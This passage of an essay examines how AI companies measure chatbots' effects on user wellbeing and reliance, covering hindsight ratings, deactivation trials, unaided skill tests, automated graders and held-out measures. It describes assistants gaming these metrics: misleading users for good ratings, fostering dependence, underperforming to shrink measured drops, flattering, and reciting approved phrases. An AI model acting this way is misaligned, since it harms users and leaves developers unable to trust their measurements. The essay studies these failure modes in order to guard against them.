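| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True gain | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected ratings only at the end of the conversation would have judged the two chatbots equally good. Immediate ratings also correlated significantly with true gain for the chatbot trained on hindsight, but not for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings. This is some of the best direct evidence that training on a rating can make it invalid.

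The method worked in a setting where the facts were in a table. Nobody has such a table for a marriage or a change of career, so the simulator would have to guess. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator gives the chatbot no incentive to mislead people, because the simulator's errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells them. But a chatbot could still steer people towards choices whose outcomes the simulator overestimates. If simulated people nearly always end up happy after quitting their jobs, training will favour advice to quit.

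In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information before their second rating. If training worked the same way, a chatbot could protect its ratings by discouraging risky purchases, much as Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to discourage bookings.

A company can also ask real users again later. Asking after a week could show whether people regret a rating they gave a message from Claude before it caused trouble, but it would not help with the man who believes his colleagues are plotting against him.

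### Randomised periods without the assistant

A trial can measure an assistant's effects by taking it away from some users. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for 14 days or one day. Of these users, 84.4% said they used AI most often for productivity rather than for company.

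The people who stopped using AI for two weeks became less lonely than the others (coefficient −0.10, p = 0.03). The difference remained two weeks after they had gone back to AI (−0.16, p = 0.02). They also saw more people in person and spent more time socialising. Some said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI.

In OpenAI and MIT's 28-day trial, heavier users ended up lonelier, but they had chosen how much to use ChatGPT. The new trial randomly assigned the time without AI, so it gives much stronger evidence of causation. However, participants knew they had given up AI, and people who expect a break to help may report that it did. The results for loneliness are also close to the usual threshold for statistical significance.

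Using the results of such trials as a reward would be dangerous because an assistant could score higher by making users dependent on it. Suppose the reward is the difference between users' average wellbeing with the assistant and without it. At first they average 7 with it and 6 without it, a benefit of 1. If a new version leaves people unable to cope alone, they might average 7 with it and 4 without it, which triples the measured benefit although nobody is better off. A longer break might distinguish temporary discomfort from a lasting benefit, but the most dependent users may refuse to take part, as some of METR's programmers did.

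### Performance tests without the assistant

A test of what people can do without AI doesn't depend on their opinion of their own abilities. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people on mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI improved their performance at first, but after sessions of only 10 to 15 minutes, their performance dropped sharply when the researchers took the AI away. They also became less persistent. People don't lose arithmetic skills in 15 minutes, so the immediate effect is probably on how hard they try. The experiments do not show how months of use would affect their skills.

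Together with Bastani and colleagues' study of mathematics students, this makes a strong case for including unaided tests in evaluation. But if a company rewards a small drop in performance when the AI is removed, the assistant can do well by being less helpful. For example, a student who scores 60 alone drops 30 points after scoring 90 with a good assistant, but only 5 points after scoring 65 with a worse one. Rewarding the unaided score avoids this problem but encourages the assistant to coach people for the particular test.

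Someone also has to decide which skills matter, since few travellers with GPS need to navigate by the stars.

### Transcript classifiers and expert grading

A company can also have a model or a clinician assess conversations. Their assessments don't depend on users' memory or self-image, and they cover people who never answer surveys. The main weakness is that a transcript is much better evidence of what the assistant wrote than of what happened to the user.

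To find sycophancy in personal guidance, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave proportionate praise, and spoke frankly. Staff checked a small number of the judgements by hand. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview received the same new training, and both were less sycophantic than earlier models.

Claude graded the replies in training, and an automated Claude grader also assessed the finished models. If Claude tends to mistake gentle agreement for a balanced answer, the training will reward gentle agreement and the test won't detect the problem. Independent human graders would make the test more convincing.

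OpenAI has focused on emotional reliance. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a guide that distinguishes healthy use from signs of exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment. With the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had in April 2025, that would be 750,000 people.

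The guide also sets out how ChatGPT should respond. In an automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations, 97% of a new GPT-5 model's responses followed the guide, compared with 50% for the previous version. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found 42% fewer undesirable responses from the new model. The two comparisons used different older models, so the figures aren't directly comparable. OpenAI also used the guide to teach the model, so a score based on the guide is the most likely to overstate the improvement.

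The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time about whether a response was desirable, compared with the 50% expected if each had rejected half the responses at random. Expert grading is therefore useful, but a high score from an automated grader can't settle questions on which the experts disagree.

OpenAI now includes emotional reliance in its standard safety tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that language models grade whether a response breaks its policies on unhealthy dependence. A later test uses simulated users who try to draw bad responses out of ChatGPT over a long conversation, and counts the share of ChatGPT's messages that comply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), published in August, give these results:

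| Model | Complied, May report | Complied, August report |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 96.3% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | – | 98.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 96.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 96.5% |

The share of messages that broke the policy rose from 1.1% for the June update to 3.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not find this difference statistically significant, and it saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model with real users. It also warns that its tests change over time, which may explain why the score for GPT-5.3 Instant differs between the two reports.

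Tests on difficult conversations and measurements of real use can give opposite results, so a company that looks at only one gets an incomplete picture. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance in difficult test conversations, but better in real use. Both results could be correct, because the test used very long conversations that already contained bad responses from earlier models.

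For September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance in tests for users under 18. But these scores only assess ChatGPT's messages. The blogger thezvi similarly notes in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI's mental health measures show only whether the model broke a policy. A user could come to depend on ChatGPT for every decision even if none of its messages broke a policy.

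A model trained on such a score could learn the approved phrases without changing much else. In one response that OpenAI published as a good example, a user prefers talking to ChatGPT over people, and ChatGPT tells them that they deserve human connection too. It then asks what makes talking to ChatGPT feel easier. A therapist might ask the same question for good reasons, but it also invites the user to keep chatting. Only the user's later behaviour could show whether the response helped.

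### Held-out measures

Any of these measures can fail when used as a reward, so a company should keep at least one out of training. A general wellbeing survey is a good candidate, because its errors are more likely to cancel out when the old and new models are compared if training has not favoured higher answers.

Consider again the company that trained its assistant to lower the share of users who say they rely on it too much. Suppose it now randomly assigns 400 people to the old model and 400 to the new one for two months. It also collects three measures that it didn't use in training:

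| Measure | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Say they rely on it too much (used in training) | 20% | 10% |
| Average wellbeing, from 0 to 10 (held out) | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Logged use per day (held out) | 30 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Fail a routine task without the assistant (held out) | 30% | 42% |

Reported reliance has halved, but people use the assistant more and manage less well without it. A difference of 12 percentage points in failures would very rarely occur by chance in groups of this size. The new model has probably changed how people see their reliance without reducing it.

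The log alone would not justify this conclusion, because people might use a better assistant more. If the failure rate had stayed at 30%, that would be a reasonable explanation. Even the full results don't prove that anyone is worse off, since some users may not care whether they can do the task alone. The company should find out by talking to them before it releases the model. The unchanged wellbeing score isn't very reassuring either, because a survey of this size would often miss a difference smaller than about 0.2 standard deviations.

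Training can distort the results of a wellbeing survey even when the survey is kept out of training. If the company trains on thumbs ratings, the assistant may learn to flatter people, and flattery could also raise their survey answers. A held-out measure is more useful when its errors have different causes from the reward's errors. Logs and unaided tests meet this condition better than a second questionnaire does.

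The company can also turn a held-out measure into a target by repeatedly using it to choose models, even if it never trains on that measure. Suppose it builds five versions of each release and keeps the one with the best survey results. The versions' effects on true wellbeing and on reporting error are independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The winner's score will be about 0.08 above the average, and half of that will be reporting error. If each new set of versions starts from the last winner, reported wellbeing will rise by about 0.8 over ten releases, but true wellbeing will rise by only 0.4.

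Using the measure only to block clearly bad releases reduces this problem. But if the company keeps revising a blocked model until it passes, it is again selecting for good survey scores. It would do better to save one measure for occasional audits run by people outside the product team.

### Objection: logs reward the wrong behaviour

Replacing surveys with usage logs could make matters worse. A company that rewards more use will get an assistant that keeps people talking. Video platforms had the same problem with viewing time. Rewarding less use penalises people who benefit from using an assistant a lot. A blind man who has it read his letters and describe his surroundings may use it for six hours a day, and a version that cut this to two hours could leave him much less independent.

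This is a good reason to keep logs out of the reward, but they can still serve as a check. In the example above, the company responds to the extra 15 minutes by looking at the unaided test and asking people what they use the assistant for, without rewarding or punishing the extra time. The blind man's answer would be enough in his case, but for a student who uses the assistant six hours a day, the company would also want to know what she can do without it.

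### Objection: overruling people's reports is paternalistic

A widower talks to a chatbot every evening and says it makes his life better. If a classifier labels him as too attached, the company may be putting its idea of a good life ahead of his. People have authority over their own lives, and the experts who would overrule him don't always agree with one another. Outside judgement can also ignore people's circumstances. Anthropic found users who had turned to Claude because they could not see or afford a professional. A response that refers these users to a professional might satisfy a grader but leave them without help.

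The objection is right about feelings and goals. The widower knows better than any classifier whether he enjoys his evenings, and it is up to him how much company he wants. But he can be wrong about how many hours he used the chatbot last month, or whether he would see more of his friends without it, and he might want to know. A company could show him his log, offer him a trial week without the chatbot, and let him decide what to do about the results.

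A company can respect each person's choices and still decline to train on their answers, so that it doesn't reward a model for changing what millions of people report. Some paternalism will remain, because somebody has to choose each assistant's default behaviour. For example, OpenAI teaches ChatGPT to encourage real-world connection, though some users would rather it didn't. A company can reduce this paternalism by asking people in advance what kind of help they want, and then following that earlier answer even if they ask for something else in a weak moment.

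### What developers disclose

AI companies have published a fair amount about how they judge their models' responses, but little about how they use people's reports of their wellbeing. Anthropic has described its training against sycophancy, but not how much of this training it did or how heavily it weighted the rewards. It has begun to monitor whether Claude's guidance preserves users' autonomy, and hopes to study this further.

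In its October 2025 account, OpenAI disclosed the main categories in its guide, the clinicians' role and the estimated share of users with signs of attachment. It used the guide both to teach the model and to track the results, so those scores are not a held-out measure. It mentioned user research but did not explain what it asked people or whether their answers affected the reward. It also did not say whether the automated graders in its tests supplied rewards in training.

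Neither account includes a test of what users can do without the assistant, or a comparison of users' reported reliance with their logs. Both companies could run such studies on their own users. Meta and Kuaishou have published the questions they ask viewers, how they train on the answers, and the results. If chatbot developers published as much, outsiders could judge whether a fall in reported reliance was likely to be real.
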